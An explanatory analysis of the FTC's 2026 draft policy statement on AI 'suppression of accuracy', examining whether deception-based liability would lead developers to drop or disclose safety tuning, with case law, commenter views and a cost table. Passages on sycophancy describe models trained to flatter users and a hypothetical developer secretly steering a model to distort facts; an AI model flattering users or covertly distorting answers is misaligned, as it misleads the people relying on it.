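# Do deception-based AI rules lead developers to drop safety tuning instead of disclosing it?

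## Safety tuning and the law of deception

Safety tuning is the training or configuration that makes an AI model refuse, soften, redirect or rebalance its answers to prevent harm. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, or that adds a crisis line to an answer about suicide, usually does so because its developer trained or configured it to. In the United States, safety tuning can fall under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's draft *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026), a developer may be deceiving users if it steers a model's answers away from what they reasonably expect and does not tell them. Such a developer can disclose the constraint, or drop it and have nothing to disclose. Which response the rule encourages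 depends on how developers build constraints into a model and what the law counts as deception.

### How developers shape a model's answers

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer feeds the model a very large collection of writing and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which word or word fragment comes next. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. The developer has already made choices by this point, including which writing to put in the collection.

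Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. The developer usually starts by training it on sample conversations that contain the kind of reply it wants. The next step is learning from human feedback, in which raters compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, following the developer's written guidelines. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score, r. The standard method fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores two points higher, a rater picks it about 88 percent of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that it produces higher-scoring replies. If the developer instructs raters to choose a refusal over a recipe for poison, such refusals score higher and become more frequent. But the same score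 also reflects the raters' taste for accuracy, politeness and brevity, so the process does not give the developer a clear list of the constraints it has put in.

Other controls are outside the model's weights. A system prompt is text that the developer, or a company building on the developer's model, places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It might include an instruction to decline legal advice. Filters are separate programs that check the request before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user, and block what they flag. Routing sends some requests to a different model, such as a more cautious one when the topic is self-harm. If someone asks how many sleeping tablets are dangerous and gets a guarded reply, any of these controls could have produced it, and the user generally cannot tell which. The developer can delete a line of a system prompt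 in minutes, but undoing a behavior learned in post-training takes more training and a new round of tests.

No version of a chatbot is free of such choices. For *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. ChatGPT named Franklin Roosevelt, Albert Einstein and Martin Luther King, while Claude and Gemini both replaced Einstein with Henry Ford. No one could reasonably call one list accurate and the other distorted. But one prompt to each chatbot proves little, since the same chatbot can give different lists on different occasions. ZwillGen makes a stronger point about factual questions. A model generates its answers from statistical associations, so every developer has to decide how uncertain an answer may be before the model should output "I don't know" instead of a guess.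 A more permissive setting yields more answers and more errors.

ZwillGen concluded from this that regulators would be measuring deviation from a benchmark that does not exist. That goes too far, because a developer can run the same model with and without one line of a system prompt and compare the replies. If the line makes the replies worse by a standard the developer itself advertises, a regulator can use the difference as evidence. The argument does show that nobody can demand a chatbot without design choices. A regulator has to identify which choices are wrongful, and under deception law that depends on what the seller led buyers to believe.

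### The deception test

The FTC (1983) set out its test in the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress that drew together the principles of decided cases. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices or conduct. The FTC need not show that anyone was actually misled.

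If a dealer advertised a former rental car as "never rented", that would be an express claim, and the words themselves would establish its meaning. "One careful owner", beside a photograph of a family, would be an implied claim. To interpret an implied claim, the FTC looks at the net impression of the whole advertisement, and if the meaning is not evident from that, it needs outside evidence such as surveys or expert opinion. The dealer is liable for a false reading that a significant minority of reasonable buyers share, but not for every outlandish misunderstanding.

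A seller can also deceive by saying nothing. In *Peacock Buick*, a 1975 case that the FTC cited in its statement, the Commission held that sellers of late-model used cars misled buyers by failing to reveal certain earlier uses. The price and the setting mattered because someone paying close to list price was likely to assume that no previous use had substantially impaired the car's value. If buyers have no such belief, an omission is not deceptive, "even if providing the information would benefit consumers". The agency cannot always presume that the belief exists. In 1976 the Commission dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its own lawyers had not shown that buyers thought they were handmade by Alaska Natives. By the same reasoning, hiding a chatbot's system prompt is a deceptive omission only if the prompt contradicts something that users reasonably believe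 about the product.

The FTC generally does not act against puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, such as "the best deal in town". Whether a phrase counts as puffery can depend on its context. When the seller of a television antenna called it an "electronic miracle", the Commission refused to treat the phrase as puffery because the advertisement was full of grossly exaggerated claims and the phrase made them more believable.

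The rental history is material if it would matter to buyers. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are implied claims the seller meant to make and information about safety, cost or a product's central characteristics. It promised "special caution" with other implied claims. It also takes consumers' preferences as given, so it does not ask whether buyers are right to avoid former rental cars. A chatbot's safeguard is therefore material if users would choose a different chatbot on learning of it, however much good it does them. Unfairness, the other ground for liability under Section 5, involves weighing a practice's benefits against the injury it causes, but deception does not.

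Good intentions are not a defense to deception liability either. A dealer who hid a car's rental history to spare an anxious buyer would be as liable as one who hid it for profit. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, criticized much of the agency's 2026 proposal. But in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he agreed that a company's motive is irrelevant to deception liability. Intent counts only as evidence, in that the FTC presumes a reading of an advertisement is reasonable if the seller intended to convey it.

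A seller can avoid deception by telling buyers the truth in what lawyers call a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure. The text has to be legible and understandable, and it has to reach people who do not read the whole advertisement. Fine print may fail to correct a headline, and honest labeling does not necessarily cure a dishonest advertisement. In *Peacock Buick*, the contracts indicated that buyers did not need credit life insurance to get financing, but salespeople had talked some buyers into ignoring that statement. If a false claim attracted the customer, correcting it before the sale may still be too late. The disclosure required depends on the impression it has to correct, and the Commission has accepted fine print for a qualification of minor relevance. For online services, Sayyed endorsed the view that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is inadequate.

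None of this is new law for AI companies. In Sayyed's account, the clearest cases concern express claims that can be checked, such as that a product replaces a lawyer or detects weapons. The law is less settled on unstated constraints on a chatbot's answers. In *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a March letter to the FTC, the think tank TechFreedom counted thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI on the agency's website. None appeared to have been decided on the merits by a court, the Commission or an administrative law judge.

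### What the FTC can do to a violator

FTC investigations are mostly confidential. The agency can send a company a civil investigative demand, which compels documents, testimony and written answers. If it then has "reason to believe" that the company is breaking the law, it can bring a complaint before an administrative law judge or ask a federal court for an injunction (FTC, 2025). A company can settle by signing a consent agreement, in which it admits no liability but gives up judicial review. After a public comment period, normally thirty days, the FTC decides whether to make the order final.

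The FTC's administrative orders expire after 20 years and federal court orders never do, according to Bloomberg Law's *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026), an opinion piece. The 20-year default dates from 1995 and may not last. MLex (2026) reported in June that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had ordered staff to examine whether it still makes sense. The FTC can also reopen and set aside its own orders, as it did with its final order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

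The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes that a first act of deception does not normally bring a fine. Civil penalties become available once an order or a rule prohibits the conduct. In July 2026 the maximum was $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). If a company continues to disobey an order, each day counts as a separate violation.

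| What the company did | Money the FTC can seek | What the FTC must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived consumers, with no earlier order or rule on the point | Redress for consumers, no civil penalty | A final administrative order, then proof in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Broke an FTC order against it | Civil penalties | A breach of the order |
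| Did what the FTC had condemned in a litigated administrative case against another company | Civil penalties | Actual knowledge that the practice is unlawful |
| Broke a trade regulation rule | Civil penalties and redress | For penalties, knowledge that the rule prohibits the act, actual or fairly implied; for redress, consumer injury from the breach |

Until 2021 the FTC had a quicker way to recover money from first-time violators. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act provides for injunctions, and courts long read it as allowing refunds as well. That consensus ended in 2019, when a federal appeals court overturned its own precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The Supreme Court resolved the question in a case about deceptive payday lending. A district court had ordered the lender to pay $1.27 billion, but the justices held that Section 13(b)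 authorizes neither restitution nor disgorgement (the surrender of profits), according to Justia's summary of *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021).

The ruling's cost to consumers is disputed. Senator Maria Cantwell, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell-Led Bill Would Restore FTC Authority to Return Billions to Consumers*, put FTC refunds at $11.2 billion in the five years before the decision and $2 billion in the five years after it. Republican Senator Ted Cruz, in the committee's *Cruz Lauds Success at FTC, Calls for Consent Decree Reform*, credited the agency with returning more than $3.2 billion in a single year, so the two senators cannot be counting the same payments. Cantwell and other senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to restore the agency's lost power, and House members did the same in August, as reported in MLex's *House members reintroduce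 consumer protection bill* (2026).

For now, a developer facing a first complaint over hidden safety tuning would mainly risk an injunction or a long-term order. To obtain redress, the FTC would have to meet the "dishonest or fraudulent" standard, which looks difficult where developers had no notice from an earlier decision that such tuning was deceptive.

### The force of a policy statement

In a policy statement, the FTC announces how it reads Section 5 and which cases it means to bring. The statement does not bind companies, and the agency must still prove every part of the deception test in each case. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts interpret statutes without deferring to the agency's view, as Sayyed noted. They may still give weight to a reading that reflects thorough consideration, which is partly why TechFreedom urged the FTC to take public comments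 on AI. The FTC could base its 1983 statement on a body of decided cases, but it had no comparable body of AI decisions to draw on in 2026.

The FTC must issue a trade regulation rule under Section 18 of the FTC Act to create a binding duty. It must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, define it specifically, and offer informal hearings with limited cross-examination. Once a rule is in place, the agency can seek penalties for a company's first violation. Rules can still be reversed. After losing in court, the FTC (2026) withdrew or rewrote three recent ones, on subscriptions, car sales and non-compete clauses. A policy statement is easier to withdraw. In September 2026 the agency rescinded a 2021 statement on health apps, calling it "obsolete", according to MLex's *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement* (2026).

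Companies may obey even a nonbinding statement. TechFreedom quotes a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, acknowledging that regulated parties sometimes feel "they have no choice other than to comply". In 2024, before becoming chairman, Ferguson raised a related objection to agencies announcing "de facto rules" through policy statements. An investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court, so a developer might well change its model because of a statement that no judge would enforce.

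### Deception, disclosure and safeguard rules

Developers make different changes to satisfy different kinds of rules. A deception-based rule penalizes a mismatch between claim and product, and according to Sayyed, the underlying design choice does not itself create liability. The car dealer, for example, may keep selling former rental cars. A dealer in breach can comply by telling buyers about the rental history, or by keeping the advertisement and no longer selling such cars.

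A rule that requires disclosure outright applies regardless of what the seller has claimed. Most American used-car dealers must post a Buyers Guide in each car's window stating whether the car comes with a warranty, even if they never advertised one. Similarly, the R-Value Rule for home insulation prescribes a test of insulating power and requires sellers to disclose the result in their advertising. The FTC based this general duty to disclose on unfairness, because buyers without a standard measure could not reasonably avoid a bad choice.

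A safeguard rule requires a change to the product itself. New cars must have seat belts, for example, and a manufacturer that leaves them out cannot comply by putting a notice on the windshield.

Suppose a chatbot has a hidden instruction to withhold information about lethal doses from users who seem suicidal. If a safeguard rule required the instruction, deleting it would break the rule. A disclosure rule could require the developer to publish its policy on such requests whether or not it had a safeguard, but if the rule covered only existing constraints, a developer with none would have nothing to report. Under a deception-based rule, either telling users about the instruction or deleting it would end the mismatch between what users are led to believe and what the chatbot does. But if the developer has also promised to protect vulnerable users, deleting the instruction would create a new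 mismatch.

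## Which undisclosed constraints the FTC's 2026 proposal would reach

The FTC proposal grew out of a dispute over state law. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the agency to explain when Section 5 preempts, or overrides, state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The order criticized a Colorado statute that required measures against discrimination by AI systems. The FTC had 90 days to respond and missed the deadline by almost four months. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) recounts that Colorado had by then repealed and replaced the statute, and that some observers had assumed the agency would drop the matter.

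The FTC's commissioners voted 2-0 to approve the draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and released it on July 1, 2026. In the announcement from the FTC (2026), chairman Andrew Ferguson asked businesses and consumers about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The draft appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, and the comment period closed on July 31. The agency does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

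### From marketing to liability

Earlier FTC initiatives on AI largely concerned false claims about what products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The proposal instead addresses the objectives that a developer builds into a model.

The FTC contends that AI companies have represented, expressly and by implication, that their systems aim for the best output possible within technical and resource limits. It cites marketing copy and blog posts, much of which *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) reproduces. OpenAI wrote that it was working to make its systems "more useful and reliable". Anthropic called its chatbot Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI presented Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers". The FTC also relies on the nature of the product, reasoning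 that a company that sells a tool for solving problems implies that the tool will try to solve the customer's problem.

The FTC says consumers have come to trust these systems on schoolwork, health, money and relationships, and accept their answers without further checking more than 90 percent of the time. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the agency concludes that users expect accuracy by default, even from a system with several aims.

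The FTC calls it steering when a company directs outputs toward objectives that users did not set and would not expect. The agency's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort a factual answer to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices". In ZwillGen's reading of the draft, the test is whether the developer deliberately made answers worse to serve some other goal.

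The FTC considers the promise of the best answer material because people use it to choose between systems. If a developer's "hidden agenda" worked against them, they might pay for a service that does not behave as advertised or rely on worse answers (Consumer Finance Monitor, *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy*, 2026).

A state law would not excuse the developer either. Suppose Colorado law leads a company to adjust a model so that its recommendations do not disadvantage one group. If the company does not disclose the adjustment, the FTC could call the silence deceptive whatever the state required. Sayyed accepts this much. In a 1976 case against the retailer Spiegel, a federal appeals court let the FTC find a violation even assuming Illinois law allowed the conduct.

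The FTC went further and asserted that Section 5 preempts any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. Sayyed and Moriarty both reject this argument as applied to Colorado, because a developer can obey the state and tell users it has done so. If the FTC is right, a developer could drop the adjustment and treat the state requirement as void. Otherwise, dropping the adjustment could break state law, and the developer would have to keep it and disclose it to satisfy both governments.

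### Where the FTC drew its boundaries

The exemption most relevant to safety tuning, in footnote 40, covers refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, as well as limits imposed for cybersecurity. American courts recognize only a few narrow categories of unprotected speech, such as incitement, true threats, fraud and child sexual abuse material. Much of what chatbots decline to write, from explicit fiction to advice on picking locks, is lawful, so the exemption covers much less than what developers train models to refuse.

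In footnote 46, the FTC distinguishes errors caused by technological limits from deliberate design. It does not treat a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, as deceptive in itself. ZwillGen's example of a technological error is a model that correctly names Tom Cruise's mother but may fail to name her son, because it learned the association in only one direction. But developers also choose how readily a model guesses, so the distinction is less clear than the footnote implies, and a developer might try to pass off a chosen restriction as a technical limit.

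In footnote 37 the FTC admits that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw", but it says a company clearly crosses it by forcing a system to put a single ideological objective above everything else. Few real safeguards fit that description. A rule about suicide, for example, competes with many other objectives in the same model, and most people would not call it ideological. Elsewhere in the draft, though, the FTC describes the violation more broadly, as steering toward any objective that users would not expect. Moriarty points out that the same reasoning could cover a chatbot whose product recommendations favor advertisers, or one trained on data that its developer obtained unlawfully. A later Commission could apply the broader wording to safety tuning without revising it.

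The FTC also concedes that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once, and that this "will often be consistent with consumers' reasonable expectations". For most safety tuning, this concession matters more than the exemptions because it covers lawful content. But the FTC does not explain which objectives consumers expect.

A developer could keep an unexpected constraint if it changed users' expectations by telling them clearly that the system puts certain objectives ahead of what they request. A single notice that later disappears into fine print probably would not be enough, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The further the system departs from expectations, the more "persistent and prominent" the notice must be. Steptoe found little guidance in the draft on what would suffice in practice. The FTC says the notice has to dispel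 the belief that the system aims for the best possible answer, so the company would be publicizing a drawback of its own product.

### Sorting the hard cases

The results below apply the FTC's test and footnotes to six common constraints, because the FTC did not go through ordinary safeguards one by one. A court could disagree with any of these results.

| Constraint | Likely position | What could change it |
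|---|---|---|
| Refusing weapons instructions | Exempt, or within users' expectations | A falsified answer in place of an open refusal |
| Warning that bleach and ammonia produce toxic gas | Outside the theory | Very little |
| Withholding lethal doses from a user who seems suicidal | Unclear | Evidence of what users expect |
| Giving cautious medical answers | Unclear | Tests showing that the caution makes answers worse |
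| Reducing flattery | Mostly outside the theory | A product sold for encouragement |
| Correcting bias in a hiring tool | Exposed | Disclosure to the employer, or proof that the correction improves accuracy |

A chatbot that refuses to help someone who has announced an attack should fall within footnote 40, because giving such help can be a crime. A general question about nerve agents is harder to classify, since a chemistry textbook may lawfully cover some of the same material. But ZwillGen observes that current models uniformly withhold dangerous or criminal information, so users have reason to expect a refusal. Users can also tell from an open refusal that the model has withheld an answer, which they could not tell if it silently altered one step in a recipe. A customer who paid for "unfiltered" answers could still be misled, because the refusal appears only after the purchase.

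The Consumer Technology Association (2026), a trade group, used the bleach example to argue that accuracy and safety can conflict. If a user asks whether it is possible to mix bleach with ammonia, it said, the purely factual answer is yes, and a safer answer explains that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The example does not show a conflict, because the warning is also accurate and almost anyone asking would want it. Adding a crisis line to an otherwise complete answer about suicide is similar.

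The case is different when a chatbot withholds a true answer, such as a lethal dose, from a user who seems suicidal. Lethal doses appear in medical references, so footnote 40 offers no obvious protection, and the FTC presumes that health information is material. The developer would have to rely on the concession about multiple objectives. Many people probably expect a chatbot to hold back in that situation, but users who ask for the dose may not, and the FTC cited no evidence about what either group believes.

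Whether the proposal would reach medical caution depends largely on facts that only the developer has. A chatbot may tell a user with chest pain to see a doctor without naming the likely cause. If the model often gets causes wrong, that caution makes its answers more reliable. But if the company's own tests show that the model usually gets them right, and its lawyers asked for the hedge anyway, the user gets a worse answer so that the company can reduce its legal risk. The company's exposure under the proposal is greater if it advertises the model's medical ability. The FTC would need the test results to tell the two situations apart.

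Training on human ratings tends to make models flatter users, because people like agreement. ZwillGen asked whether a developer that trains a model to resist this tendency has overridden users' objectives or prevented inaccuracy. If users expect accuracy, as the FTC maintains, the developer has prevented inaccuracy, at least on factual questions. Someone who wants encouragement before a job interview may reasonably expect something else. The FTC's theory better fits a developer that deliberately trains a model to flatter users so that they return, while advertising a truth-seeking assistant. That developer would be giving users worse answers for an undisclosed purpose.

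Correcting bias in a hiring tool is the FTC's clearest target. In the draft, the agency predicts that companies will put "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy to avoid liability in Colorado and then hide what they have done. The state's replacement law, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives consumers rights over automated decisions and requires disclosures about them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. Moriarty describes the revised law as measuring bias against existing federal and state civil rights laws. The FTC wrote in a footnote that the new law "poses many of the same concerns" as the original. State penalties may also be delayed, because in April a federal court barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the original law or amendments to it until the state finishes its rulemaking and the court rules on a challenge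 by xAI.

Whether the correction suppresses accuracy depends on what the tool is meant to predict. Suppose a company's managers favored men for years, and a vendor trains a tool on their decisions. The tool may accurately predict whom those managers would have hired but misjudge who would do the job well. Removing the bias would make it more accurate for the employer's purpose. ZwillGen gives facial recognition as a parallel. Early systems learned mostly from white male faces and worked less well on women and people with darker skin until developers improved the training data and tuning. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also rejects the assumption that addressing bias lowers accuracy. The FTC would have a better case against a vendor that knowingly gave up predictive accuracy to equalize selection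 rates, didn't tell employers, and advertised its ranking as the most accurate on the market.

Even then, the employer might expect a correction. Beaudet, writing for the industry group The Digital Chamber, reports that its members already test for bias and fix it to meet federal and state law, contracts and their own risk standards. An employer that could face a discrimination suit has good reason to want bias fixed. The applicant is affected by the result, but usually did not choose the tool and never saw its advertising.

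Under this classification, the proposal gives developers little reason to change the refusals that guard against the most serious harms. Developers' exposure comes from softer tuning, where the model answers but hedges, rebalances or omits something without any sign to the user.

### How well the premises hold up

The case for the proposal is strongest where users cannot detect a constraint. Szóka and colleagues contend that the market can deal with bias because people can put the same question to several chatbots and switch. That works for a visible slant, but not if every chatbot leaves out the same fact or the user never thinks to compare. Sayyed, despite his criticism, agrees that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know when its objectives differ materially from what they expect.

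The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, called the proposal an important step. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) uses Pew Research Center surveys and browsing data to show that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, and that people who see an AI summary in their search results click on a source cited in it only 1 percent of the time. FDD also wanted developers to label answers that rely heavily on media controlled by adversarial governments. That would extend the theory well beyond steering, since a model can absorb such material from the web without its developer deciding to favor it.

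Moriarty offers a narrower defense of the legal analysis. As he reads it, the FTC would police what companies say about their models, not the models' output, so a company could build a progressive chatbot as long as it did not claim otherwise. Szóka and colleagues reply that the agency cannot judge a claim of objectivity without judging what is objective. They recall that in 2004 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he would have had to evaluate the news itself. Their reply is persuasive for slogans about fairness but much less so for a claim such as "we do not filter medical answers", which an investigator could check without taking sides.

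Much of the marketing the FTC quoted may be puffery. Szóka and colleagues compare it with the 1910 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which promised the "sum of human knowledge". They also cite a 2020 appeals court decision against PragerU, a conservative media group that had sued over YouTube's moderation of its videos. The court held that YouTube's statements about free expression were too vague to support a claim of false advertising. Sayyed also objects that the FTC combined different companies' slogans into one promise by the whole industry.

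*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), from those two digital rights groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), makes the same point when it notes that "unfiltered" Grok and "safe" Claude do not carry the same promise. The developers' legal exposure should therefore differ. A developer that advertises safety has given users some notice of safety tuning and would undercut its own advertising by removing it. If a developer advertises unfiltered answers, a hidden filter would contradict what it led users to expect. "Unfiltered" is also less vague than "truth-seeking", because an investigator can look for filters.

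If the slogans don't support a deception claim, the FTC would have to rely on what developers leave unsaid, and its own precedent makes that difficult. In *International Harvester*, a 1984 case about tractors that could spew hot fuel, the agency's lawyers argued that a company implies a basic level of safety by offering a product for sale. The Commission refused to call such a pure omission deceptive, because deception would then have had practically no limits, and treated it as an unfair practice instead. Moriarty considers the implied promise of a best answer similar to the theory the Commission rejected. The FTC took no position in the proposal on unfairness, which would require it to weigh the benefits of a safeguard.

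The evidence of reliance is thin. The figure of more than 90 percent comes from a Forbes article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7 percent of users checked facts and claims that mattered. Szóka and colleagues remark that users who didn't check may have been busy, lazy or not very invested in the answer. Even if users do trust chatbots, that doesn't show what they think the developer is aiming for. Sayyed notes that someone who trusts a chatbot may expect it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. Surveys could test what users expect, but the FTC cited none. According to Sayyed, the FTC based its claim that companies may be secretly training models to distort facts on a single Fox News article about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

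Sayyed's most important objection for safety tuning is that the exemptions do not follow from the FTC's theory of deception. An undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from an objective just as much as an answer shaped by an undisclosed concern for equity. Unless evidence shows that consumers expect one and not the other, he argues, both need disclosure or neither does. Such evidence may well exist for refusals of weapons requests, given how consistently chatbots refuse them. But the FTC offered no deception analysis for the exemptions, and First Amendment protection is a poor guide to what people expect, since most parents would be surprised if a homework chatbot produced lawful pornography.

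The FTC's examples are also all associated with the political left. Sayyed lists equity, historical injustices, disparate impact and "left-wing ideology". Moriarty adds that Ferguson earlier dissented when the FTC referred a complaint against Snap, the owner of Snapchat, to the Justice Department. Around that time, Utah, Texas and Arkansas accused Snap of advertising its My AI chatbot as safe when it gave dangerous advice to minors. The federal complaint is not public, so nobody outside the government can tell how closely it matched the states' cases. A developer might still infer that Ferguson's FTC is more likely to pursue hidden political bias than missing safeguards. However, in 2025 the agency ordered seven chatbot companies to report on their safety practices in an inquiry about children.

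Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF support ZwillGen's objection that there is no neutral baseline to measure against. Accuracy has a clear meaning for a program that diagnoses disease from labeled data, but they argue that for a language model as a whole, accuracy in the strict technical sense means matching the statistics of its training text, which can differ from the truth. Sayyed gives the example of marriage advice, where several answers can be good and the FTC cannot determine the best one as a matter of fact.

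These objections rule out a general duty to give the best output, but they are no defense for a developer that secretly instructs its model to give a false date or breaks a constraint it has publicly stated. Most safety tuning falls between these extremes. For example, an answer that leaves out what dose is lethal may contain nothing false and still be worse by the user's own standard.

### Proposed repairs

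Several commenters suggested ways to narrow the theory, with different consequences for disclosure. The Consumer Technology Association asked for a safe harbor, a rule stating that specified conduct will not count as a violation. It would protect good-faith design choices to prevent harm, extending the cybersecurity exemption in footnote 40. The association's minimum list covers:

- blocking illegal content and content that facilitates violence
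- keeping graphic, sexual or violent material from users who have not clearly asked for it
- filtering content to comply with the law, or to deal with fraud and security threats.

The association also wanted protection for both warnings about likely scams and refusals to carry out fraudulent transactions. It did not list caution about self-harm or medical questions, though these might fit its broader category of user safety.

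Such a rule would remove developers' reason to drop the safeguards it covers, but also their legal reason to disclose them. It could also exempt much of the conduct that the FTC's theory would otherwise reach. The association wanted the agency to presume that users expect measures against "offensive, or hateful content", a phrase broad enough to cover some of the political steering that the FTC set out to stop. A good-faith test would also make a developer's motives relevant in an area of law where they otherwise don't matter.

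The association also pointed out that one company may train a model, a second build it into a customer service chatbot and a third customize that chatbot for its own customers. It wanted responsibility to rest with whichever company can best inform the user. Otherwise the developer might have to disclose constraints that others added, or remove features that let others add them.

Sayyed would apply one test to every undisclosed objective, whatever its content. The FTC would need evidence of a specific consumer expectation and proof that the departure from it was material. Safety refusals would no longer be automatically exempt, nor would equity adjustments be singled out among the examples. He would also limit the theory to verifiable matters, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it identified. It would not cover the viewpoint of advice or creative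 writing.

He would then expand footnote 46 to make clear that safety training and refusals "consistent with disclosed policies" do not violate Section 5. A developer could gain protection by publishing its refusal policy, an incentive the trade association's safe harbor lacks. But the FTC would have to establish users' expectations company by company, so a developer with an unpublished constraint could not know in advance what a survey of its users would show. ACT, a trade group for app makers, similarly asked the FTC to judge expectations by product and use. Under that approach, a toxicologist's research tool and a chatbot for teenagers could handle questions about poison differently without deceiving anyone.

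Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They favor factual disclosures instead, such as where a company's training data came from, its system prompt or its results on established tests. Under the FTC's approach, they argue, a company would have to announce that it puts ideology above accuracy, which is a contested description of its own choices. The difference matters in court because the Supreme Court has allowed the government to compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures. Sayyed also thinks that a safe harbor limited to factual disclosure would avoid the constitutional problem. Developers would have less to fear from such a disclosure because it would not require them to disparage their own products.

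The three groups suggest model cards, which present technical facts about a model much as a nutrition label does for food. They consider benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, too unreliable to mandate yet, though a company could use them to support claims it already makes. They find system prompts more promising because the text already exists. In a 2025 order on "woke AI" in federal purchasing, Trump let vendors meet a transparency requirement by disclosing the prompt. The groups also cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported some transparency about system prompts.

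A published prompt would show an instruction to withhold information about lethal doses from users who seem suicidal, but not the same behavior trained into the model's weights. If that behavior emerged from thousands of raters' choices, the developer might not know enough about it to disclose it accurately.

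## How a developer would choose between disclosing, dropping and relabeling

Several groups commenting on the FTC proposal in summer 2026 predicted that developers would change their models instead of explaining them to users. The Consumer Technology Association expected the threat of liability under a vague standard to make developers "limit or homogenize outputs", narrow their products and delay new features. It also warned that the FTC might push chatbots toward showing users harmful content that they didn't ask for and that they expect developers to limit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-free-enterprise law firm and policy center, thought companies would reduce their chatbots' answers to "the blandest of beiges".

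These predictions differ, but both could be true of the same company. It could drop a constraint by removing a filter on violent content and add one by training its chatbot to avoid opinions on elections. But vague answers would be a poor defense under the FTC's theory, because a hidden instruction to give them also steers users away from what they asked for. Openly refusing to discuss the subject would be safer.

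Civil rights and privacy groups made a narrower prediction, about bias correction. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) expected less accurate AI systems and weaker compliance with fair lending law. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) thought the proposal would lead businesses to "roll back compliance" with civil rights laws, because obeying a state law could now attract the FTC's attention. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2026) raised the same concern about state AI laws in general. The first two groups cite many cases of biased lending, hiring and housing systems, which show why correction matters but aren't evidence of how developers would respond to the FTC.

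Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that developers will over-comply with a standard none of them can be confident of meeting. Their example is Meta, which they say loosened its rules on anti-LGBTQ slurs after the FTC invited complaints about censorship on social media. But Meta announced its best-known loosening of those rules in January 2025, and the FTC didn't open its inquiry until that February. The inquiry therefore could not have prompted that change, though political pressure may have.

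The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicted that developers would update models more slowly, because any change could disappoint users who expected the old behavior. Its example is Fable 5, which Anthropic re-released with safety filters that send some requests to "less capable models". Cato thinks this would look deceptive under the proposal. However, footnote 40 would exempt any of these filters that serve cybersecurity, and Anthropic could disclose the others by telling users whenever it sends their request to another model.

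Law firms gave their clients more moderate advice. BCLP observed that the FTC emphasized disclosure rather than prohibition, and it recommended carefully reviewing AI tools and disclosure statements. Steptoe suggested that companies compare their accuracy claims with what their models are optimized for, check their disclosures and document their decisions about steering. Its list of practical steps does not include removing a safeguard, though a developer might still remove one if the alternatives cost more.

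### What each response costs

Suppose a developer has a safeguard that its users don't know about, and will disclose, drop or relabel it, depending on which costs least. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, are invented and show only how the choice works.

| Response | What the developer pays | Invented values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | p × F: the chance of enforcement times the loss it would cause | 5% × 200 | 10 |
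| Disclose | d + r: lost sales plus the risk that the notice is inadequate | 6 + 1 | 7 |
| Drop the safeguard | h: lawsuits, lost customers and other costs of the harm that follows | Varies | h |
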